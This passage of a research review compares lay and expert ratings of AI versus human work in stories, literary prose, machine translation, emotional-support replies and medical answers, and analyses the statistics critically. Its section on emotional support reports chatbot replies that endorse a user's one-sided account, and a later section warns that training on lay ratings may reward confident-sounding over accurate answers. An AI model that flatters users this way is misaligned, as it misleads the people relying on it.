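When the lay raters explained how they had guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each story, they described AI stories as wordy, formulaic and hard to read, and human stories as simpler and more enjoyable. They may have taken "creative" to mean elaborate or fanciful, and so given high scores to stories they didn't much like.

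#### Which features predicted the ratings

Ismayilzada and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how strongly each feature of a text goes with its score when the other features stay the same. They measured these features by computer:

- Semantic diversity is how much a story differs in meaning, on average, from the other stories written from the same three words.
- Lexical complexity is the number of different words in the story.
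- Lexical diversity is how seldom the story repeats words and phrases.
- Novelty compares how far apart in meaning the story's main words are with the figure for all the stories.
- Surprise is how much this spread of meanings changes from one sentence to the next.
- Syntactic complexity is how many layers of grammar the sentences have.

The coefficients appear to be standardised, so a coefficient of 0.5 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in the feature goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the creativity score.

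| Feature | Experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | +0.56 | -0.32 |
| Lexical complexity | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.37 |
| Lexical diversity | +0.09 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Novelty | -0.03 (not significant) | -0.20 |
| Surprise | +0.09 | -0.08 (not significant) |
| Syntactic complexity | -0.04 (not significant) | about 0 (not significant) |

The experts gave higher scores to stories that were unlike the others. The lay raters gave higher scores to stories with more distinct words and lower scores to stories that were unusual in meaning. The paper also lists surprise among the features that lowered lay ratings, but the coefficient for surprise is too close to zero to support the claim.

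The regression can't establish that a large vocabulary impressed the lay raters, because it doesn't control for whether a person or an AI wrote each story. AI stories used more words and resembled each other more, so a group that preferred AI stories for any reason would tend to produce this pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether lay raters also preferred the human-written stories that used more words.

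Simplicity also doesn't easily explain the results for both poems and stories. Porter and Machery think their readers preferred the AI poems because these were simpler than the human ones. In the story study, lay raters preferred the AI texts even though these were more complicated than the human ones.

The language models Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 served as a third group of judges and, like the lay raters, scored the AI stories higher than the human ones. Their average creativity scores were 4.26 for the AI stories and 2.41 for the human stories, a wider gap than in the lay raters' scores.

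### Blind choices between passages of prose

A larger study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), used better-qualified experts and stronger human writing. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing, who wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and details of the passage's content.

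The researchers then set up 150 blind comparisons, each between one human passage and one AI passage. Readers chose the better-written passage, and in a separate task they chose the one closer to the original author's style. The 28 writers were the expert readers but never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific. Three experts and 19 lay readers judged each pair.

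Inattention is less of a worry here than in the 2015 experiment, because readers had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

The experts were judging their own peers' work against AI, which may have biased their rankings. Writers from similar programmes may share habits of style, and might recognise and reward those habits in each other. The study can't separate this preference from better judgement of quality.

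#### From odds ratios to win rates

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, where values below 1 favour the human writers and values above 1 favour AI. For writing quality, the odds ratio for prompted AI text was 0.13 among experts (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28) and 1.82 among general readers (1.53 to 2.15). These figures are easy to misinterpret because they exaggerate how often each side won.

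The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a reader picks the AI passage with probability p, the odds of picking it are p / (1 - p). It would be natural to assume that 0.13 is this number, which would mean that experts chose AI about 12% of the time. But the researchers entered each choice in their analysis twice, once as a row for the AI passage and once as a row for the human passage. The odds ratio compares the two rows:

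odds ratio = [p / (1 - p)] ÷ [(1 - p) / p] = [p / (1 - p)]²

The odds of choosing AI writing are therefore the square root of the odds ratio. For experts, the square root of 0.13 is about 0.36, so they chose AI writing about 27% of the time (0.36 / 1.36). For general readers, the square root of 1.82 is about 1.35, so they chose it about 57% of the time (1.35 / 2.35).

The fine-tuned condition provides a check. The reported odds ratio for experts there was 1.87, and its square root is about 1.37. That gives 1.37 / 2.37, or 0.58, which is exactly the probability that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Without the square root, the answer would have been 0.65. The same conversion works for the rest of their main results:

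| AI text | Question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted | Closeness to style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | Closeness to style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

For prompted text, each odds ratio is an average over three models, so the conversion is approximate. However, the separate models' win rates for quality also average 27% and 57%.

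Experts and general readers leaned in opposite directions on the quality of prompted text, but experts had the stronger preference. They chose the human passage nearly three times as often as the AI passage (the odds ratios can be misread as showing six to eight times as often). General readers chose the AI passage about four times in seven for quality and had no significant preference on style.

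#### Differences between the models

The averages also combine very different results for the three models. The reversal was clearest for GPT-4o, with experts choosing its passages for quality 19% of the time and general readers choosing them 62% of the time. Experts also chose Gemini's passages 19% of the time, but general readers split evenly between Gemini and the human writers. General readers chose Claude's passages 60% of the time, while experts chose them 43% of the time, with a confidence interval from 33% to 54% that includes an even split. Testing only Claude or only Gemini would therefore have given much weaker evidence that the two groups disagree.

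#### Agreement within each group

The experts agreed with each other moderately well, while the general readers barely agreed. For prompted text, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for writing quality and 0.58 for style, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for general readers.

These values mean that two general readers judging the same pair for quality would agree only about 55% of the time, compared with roughly 50% by guessing. Two experts would agree about 75% of the time. Across thousands of choices, general readers favoured AI, but they agreed little on which AI passages deserved to win. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because general readers have diverse tastes. They describe the result as a distinct preference pattern "rather than mere noise", and the odds ratio of 1.82 supports this. Still, the preference is slight, individual judgements vary widely, and the lay preference for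 AI was much stronger in the story study.

### When experts preferred the AI text

Experts don't always favour human work. In a second condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, continuing its training on that author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's prose. They left out the excerpt that the human writers had imitated, so that the model couldn't reproduce it.

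The experts now chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for style. General readers chose it more often, at 70% and 80%. The inversion disappeared because the experts had come to prefer AI writing, as general readers already did.

The experts' preference depended on the kind of AI text they read, which limits what the first condition can show about expertise. A general preference for human authors should also have counted against the fine-tuned passages, at least when the experts could recognise them. It would be more accurate to say that these experts disliked how 2024 models wrote from a prompt.

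Results from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, offer a clue about what the experts disliked. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted pairs, the more strongly Pangram identified a passage as AI, the less likely experts were to choose it, while general readers didn't penalise such passages. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between detection and the experts' choices. After fine-tuning, the part due to clichés was too small to distinguish from zero.

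For fine-tuned text, the experts' agreement on quality rose to a kappa of 0.67, while their agreement on style fell slightly to 0.54. General readers agreed much less, with kappas of 0.12 for quality and 0.26 for style. So although the experts preferred the fine-tuned passages by only a small margin overall, they agreed fairly consistently about particular texts.

The confidence interval for the experts' 58% runs from 52% to 64%, but the true uncertainty is probably wider. The researchers used only 30 AI passages, one for each author, and compared each with three human passages. Their error estimates account for repeated judgements by the same reader, but not for repeated use of the same passage. With so few AI passages, a few unusually good or bad ones could change the result noticeably. This is less of a concern for the general readers' 70%, which is further from an even split.

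The comparison also favored the AI. The model was fine-tuned on complete books, while the human writers' instructions included 20 excerpts. The researchers also automatically removed errors and awkward phrases from the fine-tuned model's passages. These advantages make it harder to conclude that the AI was a better writer than the 28 people. They don't weaken the point about the readers, because experts who always preferred human writing would have preferred it to a polished imitation too.

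Results varied widely depending on which author was being imitated. With both groups of readers combined, the share choosing AI for quality ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to about 92% for Cheryl Strayed. For style, human imitators clearly beat AI for only one author, Tony Tulathimutte, with AI getting 18% of the choices. General readers made seven-eighths of these combined judgements, so the figures mostly reflect lay opinion.

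### Do the results hold for newer models?

The models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The clearest evidence from 2026 covers lay readers but not experts. In March, the *New York Times* published a blind quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson in which readers compared passages by AI and human writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text.

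That is close to the 57% among general readers in their own study, and they treat it as independent support. But the quiz takers chose to participate, and the passages and task were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The total also doesn't separate trained writers from other readers, so it can't show whether experts still disagree with the public.

Newer models could reduce the disagreement if they write from a prompt with fewer of the habits that experts disliked. Experts may then come to prefer them too, as they did with the fine-tuned model. But training models mainly to please general readers could strengthen those habits and widen the disagreement. Testing this would require a new blind comparison in which experts and lay readers judge the same passages, preferably with several AI passages for each human one, so that one unusually good or bad output can't decide the result.

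## Does inversion occur where errors can be checked, as in translation?

Lay raters have also put human translations below machine translations, although anyone who knows both languages can check a translation against the original. If a Chinese article is about three schools and the English version has three hospitals, the translation is wrong whatever the reader's taste. In the clearest case, from 2020, crowd workers scored a professional translation below the output of all eight machine systems, while professional translators found fewer serious errors in it than in any of the eight machine translations. But part of this reversal probably came from the way the workers had to compare the texts. Other lay raters mostly noticed no difference, and some ranked the translations accurately.

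### The human parity dispute

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored both kinds of translation, and the scores did not differ significantly. That year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest between systems, reported that an English-to-Czech system had scored significantly above the human translation. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) note in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that the organisers warned against concluding from this that the system had matched human translators.

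*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) re-examined Microsoft's claim and pointed out that half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher than the machine's.

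Two professional translators and three bilingual language technology researchers took part in that re-evaluation. The researchers count as lay raters here because they had no formal translation qualifications. Toral and colleagues turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. From the professionals' rankings, the human translation scored 2.25 and Microsoft's system 1.20. From the lay raters' rankings, the scores were 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not significant. Both groups ranked the human translation first, so the lay raters showed some insensitivity but no inversion. The lay raters also agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.13 compared with 0.25 for the professionals.

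Toral and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to leniency. They cite a study of 11 languages by Castilho and colleagues, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little. But five raters are too few to be conclusive, and the groups differed in native language as well as training. All three lay raters were native Chinese speakers judging English text, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker.

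Trained translators don't always prefer the human version either. Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators single sentences and asked which version better conveyed the Chinese. The translators chose the machine version 49.5% of the time and the human version 41.4%, a difference that chance could explain. When they judged whole articles, they chose the machine version 37% of the time and the human version 52%. Some errors are obvious only when sentences are read together. In one article, the system translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, one sentence later, as "Python Cultural Festival".

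WMT's 2019 contest brought new claims that machine translation systems had matched human translators from English to Russian and German to English, and beaten them from English to German. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had translators and non-translators compare the best system's output with a human translation. The non-translators were native speakers of the target language with advanced knowledge of the source language, so they were better equipped than most crowd workers. The remaining choices in this table were ties.

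| Direction | Translators: human | Translators: machine | Non-translators: human | Non-translators: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 36.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| English to Russian | 42.3% | 34.4% | 45.5% | 35.8% |
| German to English | 46% and 57% (two people) | 34% and 35% | 19% (one person) | 66% |

Only the first and last rows look like inversions, and neither is well established. From English to German, all three non-translators slightly preferred the machine translation, but their combined preference just missed significance (p = 0.06), and the two translators disagreed with each other. From German to English, the reversal is large but comes from one person. From English to Russian, both groups clearly preferred the human translation. The lay preference for machine translation therefore varied by language, and perhaps by rater, at a time when the same company's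 systems led in all three directions.

### Scoring a translation by its errors

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark each error in a translation, which shows what the rater objected to in a way that a choice between two translations doesn't. For each of two directions, Chinese to English and English to German, they took ten translations of the same news articles from WMT's 2020 contest, including two or three by humans. Six professionals per direction read the articles in full without knowing which system had produced which version, and three of them marked each segment (roughly a sentence).

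For each error, the professional highlighted the words and chose a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The scheme adapts a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A formula then turned the marks into penalty points:

| What the professional marked | Points |
|---|---|
| A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out single errors | 25 |
| A major error, such as a wrong meaning or broken grammar | 5 |
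| A minor error | 1 |
| A minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| A matter of personal opinion | 0 |

Professionals marked at most five errors in a segment, so the score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25.

Suppose a Chinese sentence means "The mayor said on Monday that the city will close three schools", and a system translates it as "The mayor said in Monday that the city will close three hospitals", without a full stop. A professional rater marks "hospitals" as a major error (5 points), "in Monday" as a minor error (1 point) and the missing full stop as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 6.1. If a second professional also gives 6.1 and a third overlooks "in Monday" and gives 5.1, the segment's score is the average, about 5.8. "Three of the city's schools are to shut, the mayor announced on Monday" scores 0 if nobody marks an error in it, however much its wording differs from the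 first English sentence above.

The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error, but Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and settled on 5 because it best combined a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. The choice hardly affects the comparison of human and machine translations from Chinese. Even if a major error counted no more than a minor one, the human translation that the crowd had scored lowest would still have fewer error points (about 1.4) than the best machine system (about 1.6).

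Marking errors still leaves room for judgement. For Chinese to English, the strictest professional gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. This difference in strictness didn't favour any one system, because each professional marked all ten versions of the same articles. Machine translations from Chinese averaged 1.8 more points than human ones, and about 1.5 of those points came from mistranslated words or phrases, the easiest kind of error to verify. The human translators lost more points than the machines for omissions and additions, perhaps because they traded some accuracy for smoother English.

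### Last by crowd scores, first by errors

WMT's crowd workers had scored nine of the ten Chinese-to-English translations in 2020. The table shows their scores beside the error points from Freitag and colleagues. The crowd scores are adjusted for how strict each worker was, so 0 is about average. Human-B is a professional translation, and the other eight are machine translations.

| Translation | Error points | Rank by errors | Crowd score | Crowd rank | Difference squared |
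|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 3.62 | 1 | -0.029 | 9 | 64 |
| VolcTrans | 5.03 | 2 | 0.102 | 1 | 1 |
| WeChat_AI | 5.13 | 3 | 0.077 | 3 | 0 |
| Tencent | 5.19 | 4 | 0.063 | 4 | 0 |
| OPPO | 5.20 | 5 | 0.051 | 7 | 4 |
| THUNLP | 5.34 | 6 | 0.028 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepMind | 5.41 | 7 | 0.051 | 6 | 1 |
| DiDi_NLP | 5.48 | 8 | 0.089 | 2 | 36 |
| Online-B | 5.85 | 9 | 0.060 | 5 | 16 |

The squared rank differences add up to 126, so the Spearman correlation is 1 - 6 × 126 / (9 × 80), or about -0.05. Human-B accounts for 64 of the 126. Without Human-B, each of the eight machine systems moves up one place in the ranking by errors. The squared differences then add up to 54, and the correlation becomes 1 - 6 × 54 / (8 × 63), or about +0.36.

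Freitag and colleagues describe the crowd's rank correlation with the error ranking as negative, but -0.05 on nine translations is no evidence of an inversion across the whole list. The Pearson correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, is much stronger, at about -0.69, but it changes to about +0.28 without Human-B, so the negative value depends entirely on that one translation. The inversion is between human and machine translations. Among the eight machine systems, the crowd's order tended to agree with the error ranking, but with so few systems a correlation would need to reach about 0.74 to rule out chance.

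Human-B's position at the bottom is fairly secure against the leading systems but less so against its neighbours. It scored 0.13 standard deviations below VolcTrans, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce with roughly 1,700 ratings for each translation. Chance could, however, produce the gap of 0.06 between Human-B and THUNLP. WMT's workers also scored a different selection of articles for each translation, so some translations may have had harder articles.

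### The effect of a reference translation

WMT asked the workers who ranked Human-B last to compare each version with a reference translation (another human translation, used as the model answer) rather than with the Chinese original. This lets people who can't read Chinese take part, but it makes it hard for them to tell a mistake from a good alternative wording, and they may mark down any version that differs from the reference.

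Toral found signs of this problem in WMT's 2019 German-to-English contest, where WMT had apparently judged a human translation against a worse reference translation. The human translation and the best system had scored about equally against that reference. Toral measured how much wording each shared with the reference using BLEU, a standard overlap score from 0 to 100, and got 35.9 for the system and only 21.9 for the human translation. Yet when his two translators read the German and compared all three texts, both preferred the human translation to the reference, by 49% to 35% and 56% to 37%.

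Freitag and colleagues also hired 70 crowd workers to rate the ten Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6 with the Chinese text alongside. Of the two human translations, Human-A came second and Human-B seventh. The order means little, because eight of the ten translations scored within 0.12 points of each other. Human-B averaged 5.03 and the top machine system 5.11. These workers seem not to have distinguished human from machine translation, whereas WMT's workers had rated machine translation above human translation.

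The reference translation is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the reversal, because the two groups of workers also used different scales and rated different selections of text. The reference can't explain why the second group failed to put the human translations first. Freitag and colleagues gave the same task and scale to six professional translators, none of whom had marked errors for that direction. Their ratings averaged 4.34 for Human-A and 4.29 for Human-B, against 4.03 for the best machine. Each segment got three ratings from the professionals and one from the crowd, but chance errors largely cancel out over 2,000 segments. Most of the remaining difference between the professionals' and the crowd's averages must come from the raters.

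### When the crowd ranked translations well

The crowd did much better on English to German. The 276 workers who rated German translations put Human-B and Human-A (different texts from the Chinese-to-English ones with the same names) first and second, as the professionals did. Their ranking of all ten translations correlates with the ranking by errors at about +0.90 (Spearman). The German speakers may have been able to follow the English originals, while few native English speakers read Chinese. Freitag and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

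The crowd workers mainly disagreed with the professionals about Human-P, a translation that linguists produced by rewording an existing one as heavily as they could. The crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine systems. The professionals ranked it third, both by overall score and by errors, with 1.41 error points against 2.02 for the best machine system. Freitag and colleagues say this supports the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate.

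The support is modest. Human-P was only 0.07 points from third place in the crowd's ratings, and the professionals also thought it the weakest of the three human translations. WMT's official English-to-German raters, a mix of researchers and translators who read the English source, had ranked it last of ten. If the cause is a taste for literal translation, crowd workers aren't the only raters who have it.

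### WMT's raters since 2020

In WMT's first evaluation, in 2006, contestants rated the translations. By 2020, crowd workers were rating translations into English, while researchers and translators rated translations out of English. The organisers then turned increasingly to professional translators. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) attributes this change to the studies by Läubli, Toral and their colleagues. The 2022 contest was the last in which people who didn't know the source language scored translations against a reference translation.

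Ul Haq and colleagues repeated that older method on ten German-to-English translations from 2022. Their crowd workers put the human translation last, whether they read the translations or listened to them. The researchers counted only workers who passed checks for consistency and attention, about a fifth of those who took part, so carelessness is an unlikely cause. WMT's official crowd ratings, with about five times as many judgements per translation, had placed the same human translation sixth. No professionals rated the ten translations, and the researchers assumed that the human one should have come first.

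The assumption that human translations are better has become harder to defend as machine translation systems have improved. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. A lay rater who now prefers a machine translation may be agreeing with the experts. The results from 2018 to 2020 are still evidence about raters, but a new study would need to establish again which translations are better.

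The 2025 raters had varied qualifications, although Kocmi and colleagues call them professional annotators. Professional translators or linguists judged translations from English into Chinese and Japanese. Charles University in Prague used linguists, researchers and students for three language pairs involving Czech. For six other pairs, the data company Toloka supplied a "paid expert crowd" of bilingual speakers who had performed well on its platform. Some of these speakers may have had no training in translation, but all could read the source text.

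For most language pairs, these raters marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. This method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), omits the error categories that Freitag and colleagues used. It draws raters' attention to specific mistakes before they choose a score, but it may miss what makes a translation enjoyable. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that raters may have rewarded error-free versions that lost the author's voice. The literary passages may also have been easier to translate because, unlike those in several other categories, they were not selected for difficulty.

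WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate nearly every 2026 entry using a contrastive version of error marking. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) presents this as a way to judge several translations at once. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released data contain 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems. Raters classed 49.1% of the errors as major but didn't label them by type, so the marks alone can't be used to separate mistranslations from clumsy phrasing.

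Comparisons between human and machine translation are becoming less common. WMT encouraged the translators who prepared its 2026 references to start from machine output, and planned to provide no human reference for many language pairs. Without an independent human translation among the entries, the contest can't show whether raters would rank one above or below the machine translations.

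## Do lay raters misjudge advice and answers from chatbots?

Lay raters often miss faults in chatbot answers that experts notice, but few studies show them ranking the worse answer higher. In the closest case, a 2023 experiment on tone, crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautiously worded answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Experts also sometimes prefer a chatbot's answer to a professional's, so lay raters who prefer the chatbot's answer aren't necessarily wrong.

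Advice, like a translation, can be factually wrong, but advice is often harder to check. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually has nothing to compare the answer with.

### Missed endorsements in emotional support

Some faults in advice aren't factual. Suppose someone writes that their sister skipped a birthday party out of spite. A kind reply might comfort the writer and also agree that the sister was spiteful, though the chatbot has heard only one side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call this agreement "endorsement" and distinguish it from "soothing", which comforts the user, and "reframing", which offers another way to see the situation.

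The researchers collected about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They had GPT-5.6 reply to each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Replies in both personas soothed more than the default replies. Those written as a friend also endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while those written as a therapist did the opposite.

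Chi and colleagues tested lay raters on 90 replies to 30 posts. They recruited 94 US adults through Prolific, and each read one post with its three replies, so each reply received about three lay ratings. The raters marked each of nine behaviours, three of each type, as present or absent. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme did the same for 60 of the replies. The table compares the lay majority's judgement with the experts' judgement in cases where both experts agreed.

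| Behaviour | Lay majority marked it when it was present | Lay majority marked it when it was absent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorsement | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

The lay majority caught 18 of 30 endorsements (60%) and correctly found no endorsement in 86% of the cases without one (the specificity). Each endorsement is counted separately, so a reply that accepted both the user's account of events and the user's moral verdict counts as two. With only 30 endorsements, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

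Chi and colleagues describe endorsement as a blind spot of lay evaluation, but the last column of the table suggests that at least part of this may be caution. The lay majority was about equally good at telling whether each of the three types of behaviour was present, but it needed more convincing to mark an endorsement than to mark soothing. If raters had marked endorsements more readily, they would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

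Noise probably accounts for some of it too. On endorsement, the intraclass correlation between individual lay raters was only 0.08. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.21, so three different raters could easily have judged the same reply differently. The experts also agreed less on endorsement (weighted kappa of 0.40) than on soothing (0.80). The average lay score agreed with the average expert score at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other, although averaging inflates the lay-expert figure.

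The lay raters also scored how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. The default replies averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the friend and therapist as equally helpful if their scores differed by less than half a point, and the result fell well within that limit. The raters noticed differences in manner, since they identified the persona 48% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

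These equal scores show that an overall rating can hide a behaviour that designers want to monitor, but not that the raters overlooked a difference in quality. The experts coded behaviours and didn't rank helpfulness, and Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. The personas also overlapped considerably. In the full set of replies, the friend accepted the user's explanation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Comparing the helpfulness scores of replies with and without an endorsement would be a more direct test than comparing the averages for three personas.

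### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

Medicine offers a firmer reference ranking, because physicians can judge whether an answer is accurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where the public consults physicians, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four practising physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if at least two said "yes" and none said "no". By this standard, 56% of the AI answers were high accuracy and 44% were low.

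The researchers selected 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and ran three experiments with 300 online participants in total. In the second experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, or slightly higher, and said they were likely to follow the advice.

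The "low accuracy" AI answers that lay raters scored level with or above real doctors' answers may not have been worse, because the four physicians checked only the AI answers for accuracy. The doctors' answers were assumed to be better because doctors wrote them. When Shekar and colleagues had experts rate both kinds of answer with the source hidden, the experts also scored the AI answers higher. An AI answer was also labelled "low accuracy" if three physicians judged it "maybe" accurate and one said "yes", so an answer could be in this group without any physician having called it wrong.

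The comparison between the two groups of AI answers is safer to draw conclusions from. Lay raters seem to have favored the more accurate group, since they rated its answers above the doctors' and the less accurate answers about the same as the doctors'. But they still placed a worrying amount of trust in the less accurate answers, which is closer to missing differences in accuracy than to preferring the weaker answers.

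One question shows why a lay reader might struggle. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. The AI answered that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader without medical knowledge could easily mistake the AI's answer for the more careful one.

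Presentation may have helped the AI as well. One doctor's advice on how a football player should tape his fingers contains several typing errors, while the AI's version is tidy. Participants in the first experiment said they understood the AI answers slightly better than the doctors' (about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.3), although the two sets of answers didn't differ significantly in length, tone or measured reading ease. Participants probably didn't favor the AI answers just because they came from AI, since those who tried to guess the source of an answer were right only about half the time.

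#### Physicians and lay raters on newer models

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers from more recent models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each answered 30 questions from a Reddit forum for medical advice, and the raters did not know which model had written which answer. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models, giving ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The lay raters rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them.

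The physicians and the lay people were answering different questions, so this is not as clear a case of insensitivity as it looks. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on each answer was. Three answers can be equally clear but differ in accuracy. The researchers also limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered their completeness scores without making them harder to read.

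Of the questions put to lay raters, the one about trustworthiness should follow accuracy most closely. For Gemini, lay people did put more trust in the answers that physicians thought more accurate. For ChatGPT, lay readers found answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. But accuracy and completeness are different qualities from ease of understanding, and a thorough medical answer may well be harder to follow. The physicians reported very few invented facts (at most one flag in 150 ratings for any model), so the lay raters had few gross errors to miss.

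The same caution applies to *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026), which reports that patients preferred AI rewrites of physicians' answers for clarity and tone, while experts placed no model above the physicians on knowledge. The paper describes its expert assessment as simulated, so this may not show a real disagreement between lay people and experts. The rewrites also stayed close in meaning to the originals, so the patients may simply have preferred a clearer version of the same advice.

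A preference for a pleasant manner is a problem when the more pleasant answer is less accurate. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, notes that answers with higher empathy ratings sometimes departed further from the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. A lay rater who gave such an answer a higher overall score because of its warmth would be ranking weaker work above stronger work. Empathy and safety were rated separately, so the ratings don't show how often that happens.

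### Confident wording and factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people see in it. In the first experiment, crowd workers checked machine-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error. Other workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors had a much smaller effect, and they are harder to spot than a refusal because a rater has to look up the facts.

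In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and persuasive. Separate instructions made the language simpler or more complex. One group of workers scored the overall quality of 1,500 texts, another marked the errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

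The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger when the writing was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated more strongly with overall quality scores (0.68) than complexity did (0.53). Better answers may sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that a confident tone raised the scores. The experiment with hidden instructions gives better evidence that tone affected the error counts.

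The workers reported a higher rate of factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written under no special instructions, while the researchers found a lower rate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. They also received the lowest scores for overall quality. If the researchers' checks were right, the workers ranked the two sets of answers in the wrong order for accuracy, which shouldn't be a matter of taste.

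This finding is tentative. Hosking and colleagues put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own annotations, and admit that these weren't strictly unbiased. They hadn't expected the reversal, and it rests on a comparison of average error rates, not on people choosing between a cautious answer and an ordinary one. Raters may also have been right to give the cautious answers low overall scores, since an answer can be accurate but say too little to help much. The models date from 2023, but readers' responses to a confident tone may have changed less than the models have. If those responses haven't changed, developers who train models on such ratings risk rewarding confidence along with quality.

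#### Attention and general impressions

Carelessness doesn't explain these results well. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question, and workers scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But the workers also marked the misplaced answers as less factually correct, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed a poor general impression and let it affect their judgement of the facts. The crowd workers who rated poems in 2015 may have done something similar when they gave almost the same scores for Skill and Appreciation.

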